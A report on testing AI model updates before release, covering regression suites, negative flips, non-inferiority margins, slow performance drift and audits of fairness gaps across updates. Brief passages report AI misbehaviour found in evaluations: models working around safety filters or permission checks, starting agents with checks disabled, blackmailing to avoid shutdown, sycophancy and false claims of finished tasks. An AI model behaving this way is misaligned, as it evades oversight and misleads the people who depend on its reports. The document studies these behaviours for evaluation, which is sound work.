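| Readmission | Accuracy for women and men | Widened | Returned to nearly its original size |
| Death | Accuracy for women and men | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia | Accuracy for women and men | Widened | Widened about as much |
| Pneumonia | Accuracy for Black and white patients | Widened | Still widened, though accuracy improved for both groups |
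| Pneumonia | Match between predicted and actual risk for women and men | Narrowed, because predictions for men got worse | Stayed steady, and was wider than the original model's in later years |

The first four rows show that leaving a model alone is not a safe alternative, because gaps can grow as patients and medical practice change. The last row shows why the size of a gap can be misleading. The gap widened because updating improved predictions more for men, who made up 91% of the cases, than for women.

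These updates were also much milder than those in a rapid retraining cycle. Davis and colleagues adjusted only how the models' scores translated into risks, two to six times per model over ten years. Full retraining could have had larger effects in either direction. Evidence from live medical products is scarce. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that fewer than 2% of the AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration reported being retrained on new data.

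The deepfake and diabetes studies both support keeping older data, or at least a varied sample of it. This is hard to combine with Cursor's kind of reinforcement learning, which needs reactions to the current model. Retraining only on the last few hours of use resembles the strategy that widened gaps in both studies. But both studies used models that sort cases into two classes, so the effect on a large language model could be smaller or larger. A developer could keep using fresh reactions and add a fixed set of examples from smaller groups to every round, but the results for DER++ suggest the developer would need to test whether this works.

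### What is known about chatbots

None of these studies followed a deployed chatbot through a series of updates. OpenAI's statements on the April 2025 update, Meta's paper on heart reactions and Cursor's account of Composer all compare versions of a product, but none reports whether quality changed differently for speakers of different languages or users of different ages. It is therefore unknown whether retraining has widened or narrowed such gaps in these products.

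The loop may be weaker in chatbots than in the simulations. The model that chose between −1 and 1 had to give everyone the same answer, but a chatbot can reply in Spanish to one person and in English to another, so improving its English doesn't have to make its Spanish worse. If each group's service were independent of the others', the left side of the stability test would be zero, and small differences in group size would not grow as the equation describes. Even then, a group that supplied very little data could get a poor model.

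But some choices affect everybody, because a developer usually sets one default tone, response length and refusal policy, and trains them on the combined feedback of all users. Petrova and colleagues found that people of different ages prefer different models, so a default that drifts towards the tastes of the most active users could drive others away. People who depend on a product for work may stay despite poor service, and the number of users would then not reveal the problem.

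Developers already have much of the data needed to look for such a loop. Most chatbots can detect the language of a conversation, and companies routinely measure how many users return. Comparing return rates by language after each update would show whether some groups were leaving faster, but developers would need to test the answers separately to find out why.

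## Testing an updated model before release

Before releasing an updated model, a developer needs to know whether it is worse than the current one at anything important. An average test score is not enough to tell, because gains on some prompts can hide losses on others. Testing takes six steps, and their order matters because people find it easy to excuse a bad result once they have seen it.

1. List the behaviours that must not get worse.
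2. Choose at least one test for each behaviour.
3. Set a margin for each test, meaning the largest loss the developer will accept.
4. Run the candidate and the current model on the same prompts, and score both with the same grader.
5. Have experts talk with the candidate.
6. Apply a decision rule written before step 4, and keep the current model if the evidence is unclear.

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) describe a similar procedure, without the expert conversations, in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*. They add that a developer who repairs a failed candidate generally needs new prompts to test it again, since the repair may only work on the old ones.

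### Building a regression suite

A regression suite is a fixed set of prompts the developer runs on every candidate. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a compact suite that covers the product's main uses and the failures seen so far, with tests of facts, policy, privacy and bias. The suite should run automatically whenever the model, the prompt templates or the product's documents change. The new responses may be worded differently from the old ones, but they should not contain new factual errors, weaker refusals or more leaks of private information.

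The developer's written rules are a good source for the list of behaviours to test. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no release test for it in April 2025. The list should also include the quality of service for different groups of users, and behaviours that the update was not meant to change, such as refusals.

Some failures appear only over several turns of conversation. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), tests with invented users exposed made-up product features, forgotten context and claims without evidence, all of which ordinary software tests had missed. The gate blocked one version for citing its sources poorly.

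A developer can test the release gate by planting a fault and checking that the gate catches it. In *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026), researchers removed key safety rules from the instructions of a system that handles support tickets. The share of responses that followed policy fell by 97 percentage points on one set of tickets and 93 on another, and the gate rejected the altered system on both. It also caught a subtler change to how the system routed tickets, which lowered the share by 8 and 2 points. But each set had only 60 tickets, so a drop of 2 points is about one ticket, and a gate that sensitive would probably stop many harmless updates too.

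### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 65 | 5 |
| Old model wrong | 7 | 23 |

If an update corrects seven answers on a 100-question test but makes five correct answers wrong, accuracy rises from 70% to 72%. The higher average doesn't help a person who relied on one of those five answers.

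The idea comes from research on image classifiers. In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), Yan, Xiong and colleagues defined the negative flip rate as the number of negative flips divided by the number of test cases. In the example, this rate is 5%. Xie and others applied it to language processing in 2021. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) added a second measure, negative flip impact, which is the share of the new model's errors that the old model did not make. In the example, it is 5 / 28, or 18%.

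In their 2024 paper *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff and colleagues studied updates of large language models, such as the one from Llama 1 to Llama 2. They found negative flip rates above 60% in some cases, and flips were more common when the overall improvement was small. Summarisation had many flips partly because its score is continuous, so even a slight drop can count as one. The team also trained a small add-on to the new model that reduced flips while keeping most of the gains.

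Sheng and Lu's *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compared successive versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In the five main comparisons, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 points. But on one set of programming problems, each new version failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems that its predecessor had solved. In another test, Qwen2.5 correctly answered that the blue whale is the loudest animal on Earth, while Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

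Sheng and Lu calculate the flip rate only over the questions the old model got right. In the example above, this gives 5 / 70, or 7%. Published rates are therefore comparable only if they use the same definition.

They also looked for ways to predict flips. The old model's low confidence predicted them fairly well on multiple-choice questions but poorly on programming, and no other measure worked best in every case. Sending the riskiest 10% of prompts back to the old model fixed some flips but lost some of the new model's improvements. Of three examples they discuss, only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points.

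Since flips are hard to predict, a developer should read them. A suite of 3,000 prompts with a flip rate of 5% produces 150 pairs of answers, few enough for a small team to review. The review shows whether the answers that got worse are trivial or concern the same topic, such as drug doses.

Some flips are only noise, because chatbots usually choose words with some randomness and may get the same question right once and wrong the next time. Sheng and Lu avoided this by always taking the most probable next word. A developer who tests with the product's normal settings can run the current model twice and measure the flip rate between the two runs. If that rate is 3%, a rate of 5% for the candidate is much less alarming than it looks.

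### Setting a margin

A margin of zero would be impractical because a candidate exactly as good as the current model would score lower about half the time by chance.

Suppose the developer will accept a rise in unsafe answers of at most 0.5 percentage points. On 5,000 prompts per version, the current model gives unsafe answers to 1% and the candidate to 1.2%. The observed rise is only 0.2 points, but the true rise could be larger. A reasonable upper limit is

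observed rise + 1.645 × standard error,

where 1.645 corresponds to a 5% chance of error. If the two sets of prompts are independent, the standard error is

√((0.01 × 0.99 + 0.012 × 0.988) / 5,000) = 0.21 points.

The upper limit is 0.2 + 0.34 = 0.54 points, so the candidate fails. With the same rates on 10,000 prompts, the limit would be 0.44 points and the candidate would pass. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, because passing requires evidence that the candidate is not worse by more than the margin.

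If a team instead released any candidate that showed no statistically significant harm, smaller tests would be easier to pass because they rarely detect harm. This rule would have accepted the candidate in the 5,000-prompt test.

Zhang, Wu and Qian compared the two rules in a simulation with 32 groups of 512 prompts each. In one group, the candidate's loss was a tenth larger than the margin allowed, which made it very hard to detect. The candidate was released in 99.7% of trials under the rule that checked for significant harm, but in only 2.6% under the non-inferiority test, which requires positive evidence that any loss is within the margin.

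Good candidates often fail too. When Zhang, Wu and Qian tried their procedure on a small digit-recognition task, it rejected every candidate, including some that were 0.7 to 0.9 points more accurate on average. The final test had only about 36 examples of each digit.

### How many prompts a test needs

The number of prompts depends on how common the problem is and how small a change the developer wants to detect. If each version answers its own set of prompts, the number per version is approximately

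(1.645 + 0.842)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates of unsafe answers. The 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the rise, and the 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%.

| Unsafe answers, current model | Unsafe answers, candidate | Prompts per version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 540 |
| 1% | 2% | 1,800 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 6,100 |
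| 0.1% | 0.15% | 62,000 |

Testing both versions on the same prompts usually reduces the number of prompts needed, because only the prompts on which the versions differ affect the comparison. Suppose the candidate gives new unsafe answers to 0.7% of prompts and corrects old ones on 0.2%, raising the rate of unsafe answers from 1% to 1.5%. Detecting that increase would take about 2,200 prompts, compared with 6,100 if each version were tested on different prompts.

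A non-inferiority test with separate sets of prompts needs about 4,900 prompts per version to rule out a rise of 0.5 points if both models have a true rate of 1%. If the candidate's true rate is 1.2%, which is still within the margin, the test needs about 15,000 per version.

Even a test with no failures leaves some uncertainty. If a model gives unsafe answers to 0.1% of prompts, a test of 3,000 prompts has about a 5% chance (0.999^3,000) of finding none. A model that passes could therefore still have a failure rate of about 0.1%, which would mean 1,000 unsafe answers a day in a product that gives a million answers a day. This estimate also applies only to prompts like those in the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released that September, warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

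All these calculations assume that the prompts are independent. Ten rewordings of one question about sleeping pills give much less information than ten different questions, so a suite full of rewordings has an effective sample size smaller than its number of prompts.

For rare harms, a developer can use prompts designed to provoke the problem. If such prompts raise the rate of unsafe responses from 0.1% to 10%, about 540 prompts per version are enough to detect a 50% relative increase between versions, compared with 62,000 ordinary prompts. This test shows which version is easier to provoke, but it is a poor measure of how often the harm will occur in normal use.

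### Conversations with experts

Experts who talk with a candidate model can notice problems that nobody thought to measure, as OpenAI's testers did in April 2025. Their impressions are most useful if they try the candidate and the current model without knowing which is which, and write down any concerns before seeing the test scores. The team can then turn a vague concern into a quick test. If three testers find the candidate too eager to please, for example, the team can write 200 prompts in which the user is wrong and count how often each model agrees.

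Longer trials can reveal behaviour too rare for a regression suite to catch reliably. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, or started other agents with the checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. A suite of 3,000 prompts would have at most about a one-in-four chance of showing behaviour that rare even once.

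### The decision rule

The rule should be specific enough that two people applying it to the same results reach the same decision. A rule for a health chatbot might include the following tests, with margins given only as examples.

| Behaviour | Largest acceptable change | If the candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people with emergency symptoms to get help | 0.5 points more failures | Block |
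| Refusing dangerous requests | 0.5 points more failures | Block |
| Correcting false beliefs about health | 1 point more failures | Block |
| Answering harmless questions that sound dangerous | 2 points more refusals | Block unless a named person approves |
| Length of responses | 20% longer | Record |

A failed test should block a release if the fault could cause serious harm or if users are unlikely to complain about it. Sycophancy tests should therefore block releases, because many people like sycophantic answers. Recording the result is enough for faults that users notice quickly and a rollback can fix, such as long-winded answers. A high score from a reward model, such as Meta's predictor of heart reactions, should never make up for a failed safety test.

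Somebody will eventually want to release a model that has failed a check, so the rule has to name who may allow it. After the April 2025 update, OpenAI promised to approve model behaviour explicitly for each launch, but did not say who would give that approval. A sensible choice is a person who understands the harm and whose targets do not depend on the launch date. That person should record the reason for the exception, the harm they expect and a deadline for the fix. Expert testers should also be able to stop a model that has passed every test, at least until someone has investigated their concern.

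Updates as frequent as Cursor's, which come every five hours, leave little time for discussion, so a program has to apply the release rule and keep the current model after any blocking failure. Jackson and colleagues do not say how large a drop would stop one of these updates. Experts can test one version a day or a week and review the changes since the last one they tested.

### Comparisons between versions in 2026

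Leading companies now publish comparisons between successive models for their major releases. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reported regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company released the models anyway, saying that changes to the system prompt on claude.ai had largely dealt with the problem and that it was working on a training fix for later models. The tests found the regressions before release, but a system prompt on claude.ai does not protect people who use the models through another company's product.

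Mythos 5.1, released that September, had mixed results.

| Behaviour | Mythos 5.1 compared with earlier Claude models |
|---|---|
| Misaligned behaviour overall | Slightly worse than Opus 5, better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 |
| Bad responses to single harmful requests | Somewhat more common than in recent models |
| Harmful requests over several turns | Handled about as well as by Mythos 5 |
| Honesty under pressure | Worse than in recent models |
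| False claims to have finished a task | Less common than in previous models |

The first row shows why a developer should choose the comparison model in advance. The same result is a regression from Opus 5 but an improvement on Mythos 5. Anthropic does not state in either card's executive summary how large a regression would have stopped the release.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handled difficult requests from real use and human testers more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refused fewer harmless requests. The company also reported that the refusal rate rose from 59% to 91.5% on a set of prompts designed to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks.

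### False alarms and lucky passes

Frequent releases mean frequent tests, and some of them will give the wrong result by chance. Suppose a developer runs 20 independent tests on every candidate, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Even if nothing has got worse, at least one test will raise an alarm in

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

of releases. With a release every five hours, that is about three a day, and staff would soon learn to ignore them.

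Lowering each test's false alarm rate to 0.25% brings the total down to about 5%. But detecting a rise in unsafe answers from 1% to 1.5% would then take about 13,000 prompts per version, more than twice as many as before. The developer could also repeat each failed test on fresh prompts and block the release only if it fails again. This takes fewer prompts, but a test that catches a real regression 80% of the time will catch it twice in a row only 64% of the time.

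When a candidate must pass many non-inferiority tests, the main risk is rejecting a good one. Adding tests does not make a harmful candidate more likely to pass, because it must still pass the one it ought to fail. But a good candidate with an 80% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests has only about a 1% chance of passing them all. Raising the chance for each test to 99% raises the overall chance to 82%, but in the earlier example this would take about 12,500 prompts per version for each test, up from 4,900.

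When many candidates are tested, one that should fail may pass by luck. Zhang, Wu and Qian simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly beyond the allowed margin. Each had less than a 5% chance of passing, but at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% error rate by the number of candidates reduced that share to 3.0%. A simpler solution is to choose the best candidate on one set of prompts and test only that one on another set.

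Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured how often updates look better by luck, using conventional prediction models on several collections of datasets. When any gain in validation score was enough to accept an update, 12.5% to 25.6% of the accepted updates were no better than the old model on separate data. That share was 38% to 64% for gains of 0.5 points or less, and at most 4% for gains above two points.

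Sunaryono's method suits developers who have too little data for two separate sets. They divide the data into three parts, choose an update using two of them and test it on the third, then repeat this until each part has been used for testing. They accept the update only if a cautious estimate of its gain exceeds a margin. At most 1.7% of the accepted updates were false improvements. The study did not include chatbots, whose rates could be quite different.

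### Small losses that add up

Small losses within the margin can add up to a large drift. With a margin of 0.1 points, 50 releases could lose five points in total. At one release every five hours, that would take less than 11 days.

Drug researchers call this problem bio-creep, and it can occur when each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last one approved. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) showed that the same could happen to medical software. They simulated updates to a diagnostic model, measuring the share of sick people it detected and the share of healthy people it cleared. An update could lower one measure by up to five points if it improved the other. Each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the next update did the reverse. Each version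 looked acceptable beside the one before it, but every two updates left both measures 1.25 points lower.

Comparing each candidate with a frozen baseline prevents this slide but is not enough alone. In another simulation, the candidates improved for a while and then alternated between decline and recovery. Comparing them only with the original version gave the worst results, because a much-improved model could lose nearly all its gains and still pass.

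Feng and colleagues' stricter policies, which compare each candidate with every version approved so far, controlled bio-creep in the first simulation. But in the second, comparing with only the latest version gave the best average performance, because the stricter policies required stronger evidence before approving an improvement. A practical compromise is to compare each candidate with both the current model and a frozen baseline, and to freeze a new baseline after any large improvement.

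The frozen baseline also makes slow decline easier to measure. If the true rate of unsafe answers is 1% for both versions being compared, ruling out a rise of 0.1 percentage points takes about 122,000 prompts per version, and few developers could run that many for every release. Ruling out a total rise of 0.5 percentage points since the baseline takes about 4,900 per version. A developer can therefore allow a wider margin against the current model, as long as it enforces a firm limit on the total rise since the baseline.

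Comparing a candidate with a baseline works only if the scoring stays the same. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested AI essay graders across five version changes. The graders' severity changed every time, and the accuracy of their scores also clearly changed in four cases. If a developer scored the baseline last year with one grader version and scores the candidate today with another, the difference could come entirely from the grader. The developer should therefore save the baseline's responses and score them again whenever the grader changes. It should also keep the baseline's weights to run the old model on new prompts.

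### When a test suite wears out

A regression suite becomes less useful as developers rely on it. They fix the failures it reveals, often by training on similar examples, and release the candidate models that score best on it. After many rounds, a high score may no longer show that a model does well outside the suite.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured this effect at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of examples, then tested how often it misbehaved in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

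| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with acceptable behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and the reasons for it | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

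Training on dilemmas like those in the test nearly eliminated the misbehaviour the test measured, but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Training on the advice examples, which looked quite different from the test, reduced misbehaviour on the test just as much and gave the best overall result on an audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on dilemmas similar to the test's, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received that training.

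Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like those in the test makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. They still consider such training sensible for narrow problems, such as a particular trick for getting past a model's refusals. A developer can therefore train on a known failure and keep it in the regression suite to check whether it returns, but the score on that test is no longer good evidence about the model's behaviour in general.

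The developer needs a second set of tests that the training team never sees and that nobody uses to choose between candidates. OpenAI updated its GPT-6 Astra report to clarify which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model, which helps readers judge how much a good score means. Even a hidden set gradually becomes less informative if the developer keeps revising candidates until they pass it, so it needs new prompts from time to time. Also running the frozen baseline on those prompts keeps results comparable over time.

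## Measuring whether an update changed a gap between groups

A change in the gap between two groups is harder to measure than a change in an average. It depends on four rates, one for each group under each model, and chance errors in all four affect the estimate.

### The paired audit

Ceross and Zhu examine an audit that compares a series of updates with what would have happened without them. Auditors collect new cases that have known correct answers and that nobody has used to train a model or decide on an update. In each reporting period, the frozen baseline and the updated model classify the same cases. Comparing last year's gap with this year's would not isolate the effect of updating, because users and data change too.

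The auditors look at two rates separately. For a model that predicts illness, the true-positive rate is the share of sick people it identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of healthy people it wrongly flags. For either rate, the change in the gap is

*D* = average over periods of (|*g*_updated| − |*g*_frozen|),

where *g* is one group's rate minus the other's and the vertical bars remove any minus sign. In words, the auditors take the size of the updated model's gap, subtract the size of the frozen model's gap, and average the results over all periods. Suppose the frozen model identifies 80% of sick men and 70% of sick women, while the updated model identifies 85% and 79%. The gap has fallen from ten points to six, so *D* is −4 for that period.

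As in other release tests, testing both models on the same cases usually makes the comparison more precise. In one of Ceross and Zhu's simulations, similarity between the two models' predictions roughly halved the variance of the measured change in the gap when the same group was behind under both models, but raised it by half when the update reversed which group was behind.

### How noise can hide a new gap

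Suppose the frozen model has a true-positive rate of 50% in both groups. The updated model still has 50% in the larger group but 55% in the smaller one, so the true gap has grown by 5 percentage points. With 500 relevant cases from the smaller group and 2,000 from the larger one, the growth measured by the audit will average only about 3.05 points.

The error comes from removing the minus signs. With samples of this size, the standard error of the frozen model's gap is

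√(0.25 / 500 + 0.25 / 2,000) = 2.5 points.

One audit might show the smaller group two points ahead and another might show it two points behind. Those results correctly average to zero, but their sizes, ignoring direction, average to two. Over many audits, the average size of the measured gap is 1.99 points for a model with no gap. The updated model's true gap is 5 points, large enough that chance seldom reverses its direction, so its average estimate is 5.04, close to the true value. Subtracting 1.99 from 5.04 gives an estimated change of 3.05 points, when the true change is 5.

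Smaller samples make the problem worse, as Ceross and Zhu's calculations for the same two models show.

| Cases in the smaller and larger group | Frozen model's apparent gap (truly 0) | Updated model's apparent gap (truly 5) | Apparent growth (truly 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and 100 | 8.9 points | 9.8 points | 0.9 points |
| 100 and 400 | 4.5 points | 6.1 points | 1.7 points |
| 500 and 2,000 | 2.0 points | 5.0 points | 3.05 points |

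Averaging over more periods does not remove the bias, which is the same in every period. Over ten periods, the average estimate is still 3.05, but its standard deviation falls to 32% of its one-period value, so the auditors would become more confident in a wrong estimate.

The bias can also go the other way. If an update closed a 5-point gap, the same audit would on average measure a reduction of 3.05 points. The worse case for a developer is an update that creates a new gap, because the audit then understates the harm.

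More cases in each period reduce the bias. If the same group is behind throughout, the auditors can also average the signed gaps and take the absolute value only at the end. In the example, that would raise the expected estimate over ten periods to about 4.4 points. This would be a mistake if the gap changed direction between periods, because real gaps would cancel out.

Auditors should publish the signed gaps in any case, because *D* cannot show a reversal. If an update changed a gap from 2 points in one direction to 2 points in the other, *D* would be zero. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 language models on pairs of job applications and found gaps in both directions. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured applicants with white-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. The newer models showed either no clear gap or a preference for Black-sounding names of up to 3.01 points.

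### More conclusions, more mistakes

An estimate also needs a confidence interval, a range meant to contain the true change in 95% of audits. A common way to calculate one is the bootstrap, in which a program draws thousands of random samples from the audit's own cases and records how much the estimate varies across them.

A percentile interval covers the middle 95% of those results. A basic interval is the percentile interval reflected around the original estimate. If the estimate is −2 and the percentile interval runs from −3.2 to 0.4, the basic interval runs from −4.4 to −0.8. The intervals are equally wide, but only the basic interval lies entirely below zero.

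Ceross and Zhu compared the two methods on 2,000 simulated audits, each with ten periods of 1,250 cases. They counted an audit as finding a reduction if the whole interval was below −0.5 points, an increase if the whole interval was above 0.5, and a negligible change if the whole interval was between those limits. They counted any other result as inconclusive. The table shows the results for true-positive rates.

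| Result | Percentile intervals | Basic intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals that contained the true change | 92.20% | 84.55% |
| Correct conclusions | 78 | 376 |
| Wrong conclusions | 3 | 43 |
| False findings of a reduced gap, included above | 0 | 13 |
| Inconclusive audits | 1,919 | 1,581 |

A team that switched to basic intervals would get a definite answer about five times as often from the same data, but the share of definite answers that were wrong would rise from 3.7% to 10.3%. In one audit, the gap had grown by 2.1 points, but the basic interval showed a reduction.

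Percentile intervals sometimes do worse than basic intervals. In the earlier example with a true increase of 5 points, they contained the true value in only 12% of audits, compared with 69% for basic intervals. A more cautious method, which guarantees coverage of at least 95%, was inconclusive in every audit. The simulations used simple statistical models, so the exact error rates would differ for other products.

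A team should therefore choose its interval method, like its margin, before seeing the results. To test the method, it can simulate audits with its own group sizes and several possible true changes, and count how often the conclusion is wrong. If the real audit is inconclusive, the team cannot claim that the update reduced the gap, and needs more cases. Trying other interval methods until one gives a conclusive result would mainly increase the risk of a wrong conclusion.

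### Why each group needs its own results

A change in the size of a gap does not show which group gained or lost. Suppose a model answers 90% of one group's questions correctly and 82% of another's. Three different updates could each halve that gap.

| Version | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 90% | 82% | 8 points |
| Better for group B | 90% | 86% | 4 points |
| Worse for group A | 86% | 82% | 4 points |
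| Worse for both | 84% | 80% | 4 points |

Ceross and Zhu found a case like this in US census data from 29 states, using models that predicted employment. Regular updating reduced the average gap in false-positive rates between Black and white people by 0.69 points, but the false-positive rate for Black people was 0.56 points higher than under the frozen model.

That result also depended on the weighting. When the researchers weighted each record by the number of people it represented, the gap grew by 0.53 points on the same predictions. A chatbot developer must similarly choose whether to count every conversation equally or every user equally. If every conversation counts equally, a few heavy users can dominate the measure.

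Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, describes a more extreme example. A loan model flagged borrowers in the lowest income quarter as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. After Narla adjusted the thresholds to equalise the groups, the ratio was 0.97, close to the ideal of 1. But the model now flagged about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from less than 4% overall, although only 20% of borrowers defaulted. The ratio alone would not have revealed this increase, part of which may have come from a change in how the software measured accuracy.

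Correcting a gap usually takes another update, which needs its own audit. *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting how many predictions the correction may change and having the new model output an explanation of the changes, so that experts would have less to recheck. The method requires data on people's groups during training, but not once the model is in use.

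### Missing demographic data

Many developers do not know their users' ethnicity, age or sex. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that data protection law can prevent them from collecting this information, and that there are mathematical limits on what anyone can infer about fairness without labelled data.

A developer can compare groups that the product already distinguishes, such as speakers of different languages. For other groups, it can recruit volunteers who agree to say which groups they belong to and to ask the system their own questions. These volunteers may differ from typical users.

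Guessing people's groups from their names is cheaper, but wrong guesses hide part of the gap. Suppose two groups are equally large and a program assigns a fifth of each to the other. Each labelled group is then a mixture of 80% and 20%, so a true gap of ten points appears as

10 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 6 points.

An update that widened the gap by five points would appear to widen it by three. This calculation assumes that the program's errors are unrelated to how well the product serves people. If the program more often misjudges the people who get the worst answers, the measured gap could shrink further.

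### Small groups and intersections

A very small group can determine the result when auditors report the largest gap between any two groups. Narla tested models on records from COMPAS, a US tool that predicts reoffending. The test set had 1,235 people, including seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. One model's largest gap in error rates was 1.000, the maximum possible. Excluding groups of fewer than 30 people reduced it to 0.296.

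Leaving out small groups makes the measured gap more stable, but then nobody checks how the model treats those people. It is better to report that these groups have too few cases to judge, and to collect more. Getting enough relevant cases can require testing many more people. If 10% of a group has an illness, finding 500 sick members means testing about 5,000.

Intersections of groups, such as older women from one ethnic minority, matter because a model can work well on average for women and for older people but badly for older women. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic groups make 40. With 100 cases in each combination, a model with a 50% chance of being right on every case would show a gap of about 22 percentage points between the best and worst combinations by chance alone.

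A developer can choose a few combinations in advance, based on complaints or known harms, and collect enough cases for each. Comparing each group's rate under the old and new versions also avoids the bias from taking absolute values.

### What an outside auditor can establish

An outside auditor must also consider that the owner may replace the model during an audit that takes months. Ajarra and Basu (2026) ask in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* what the auditor can still guarantee. They focus on statistical parity, the gap between two groups in the share of people who get a positive decision.

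In their set-up, the auditor receives a sample of the current model's decisions and does not need to know how that model works. The model's owner declares which family of models the replacement will come from, such as random forests of a certain kind. In weak auditing, the auditor estimates the current gap and finds one model in the family with nearly the same gap. In strong auditing, the auditor finds all such models, so the owner can switch to any of them without changing the gap by more than a small tolerance.

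The number of cases needed depends on how many different ways the family can treat the two groups. Ajarra and Basu call their measure of this the SP dimension. For example, straight lines can divide three suitably placed points into two classes in eight ways, but only five of these differ in how they treat the groups. Weak auditing is possible only if the SP dimension is finite. Halving the acceptable error takes about four times as many cases. According to their upper bound, a sample with 10% of its cases from one group must be about 2.8 times as large as an evenly split one.

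If the model family has unlimited flexibility, no number of cases is enough for either kind of audit. Real models have a limited number of weights, so this barrier is theoretical, but a very large model could still require an impractical number of cases.

The researchers replaced a simple model with a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 labelled cases, their estimate of the gap was off by 2.3 points on COMPAS and 0.8 points on student performance data. They leave language models to future work. Their guarantee holds only if the owner honestly declares which family of models the replacement comes from and the people being judged resemble those in the sample.

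Companies that sell access to language models make no such declaration. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models from five companies whether and how much to invest in a start-up, varying only the founder's name, gender and university. The first round ran in September 2025 and two more followed in September and October 2026, for a total of 248,400 requests.

By the second round, three of the four original models were no longer available in the same way. The fourth, GPT-4.1, kept its exact name, but its overall pattern of preferences had changed. The advantage for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and an advantage for French names disappeared.

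The evidence that the overall pattern changed is fairly good, since chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 200 times. The evidence that any particular preference changed is much weaker, because none of the individual changes passed the strictest test. Facchini also had no record of which version had answered in 2025, and could not tell whether OpenAI had changed the weights or only how it ran the model. An audit of a purchased model should therefore record the version behind every response, and the customer should repeat the audit whenever the supplier announces a change.

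### Monitoring gaps after launch

Software can also track group gaps continuously. Narla uses a running total called CUSUM to detect a gap that stays too wide. In each period, the monitor adds to the total any amount by which the gap exceeds 11 points, and it raises an alert once the total passes 10. A gap of 14 points adds 3, so starting from zero, it would have to last four periods to raise an alert.

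Narla tested the monitor on 21 combinations of model and dataset after adjusting each model to reduce its gap. Nine triggered an alert almost immediately, because the adjustment had never brought the gap below 10 points. Five others triggered an alert seven or eight periods into a simulated decline. The remaining seven never did, including one whose gap grew from 1 point to about 13. Narla chose the size of each decline, so the test does not show how quickly the monitor would detect a real one.

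Such a monitor also needs enough cases in each period. With the groups of 25 and 100 from the earlier table, the measured gap would exceed 11 points in about a third of periods even if the model were perfectly fair.

*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that can reduce this noise by pulling estimates from sparse data towards an expected value. In the usual form of this method, if the expected rate is 50% and has the weight of 20 cases, two successes out of two give an estimate of (10 + 2) / (20 + 2) = 55%, instead of 100%. But a real problem in a small group then takes longer to show up.

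The team used the tool on public records of content moderation by the Google Play Store in December 2025. Software made more than 90% of the decisions about Italian and English content throughout the month. For German, the share often fell below 80% but approached 100% at weekends, so an audit on a Sunday would have missed the difference. The records show who or what made each decision but not whether it was right, so they cannot show which language got better moderation.

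### Adapting the audit to chatbot answers

A chatbot's answer is seldom a simple yes or no, so the developer first has to decide what counts as good service. Refusal rates are easy to compare but miss differences in the answers themselves. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) found that two models refused people of different identities equally often, but how positive, polite and hesitant their answers were varied with the person's identity.

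One measure of a gap can also improve while another gets worse, so an audit that checks only one can make an update look like an improvement. In Facchini's study, the older DeepSeek model gave funded founders from elite universities about €30,000 more than other funded founders. Its successor reduced that difference to about €9,000, but the gap between elite-university founders and others in the chance of getting any money rose from 7 percentage points to 33.

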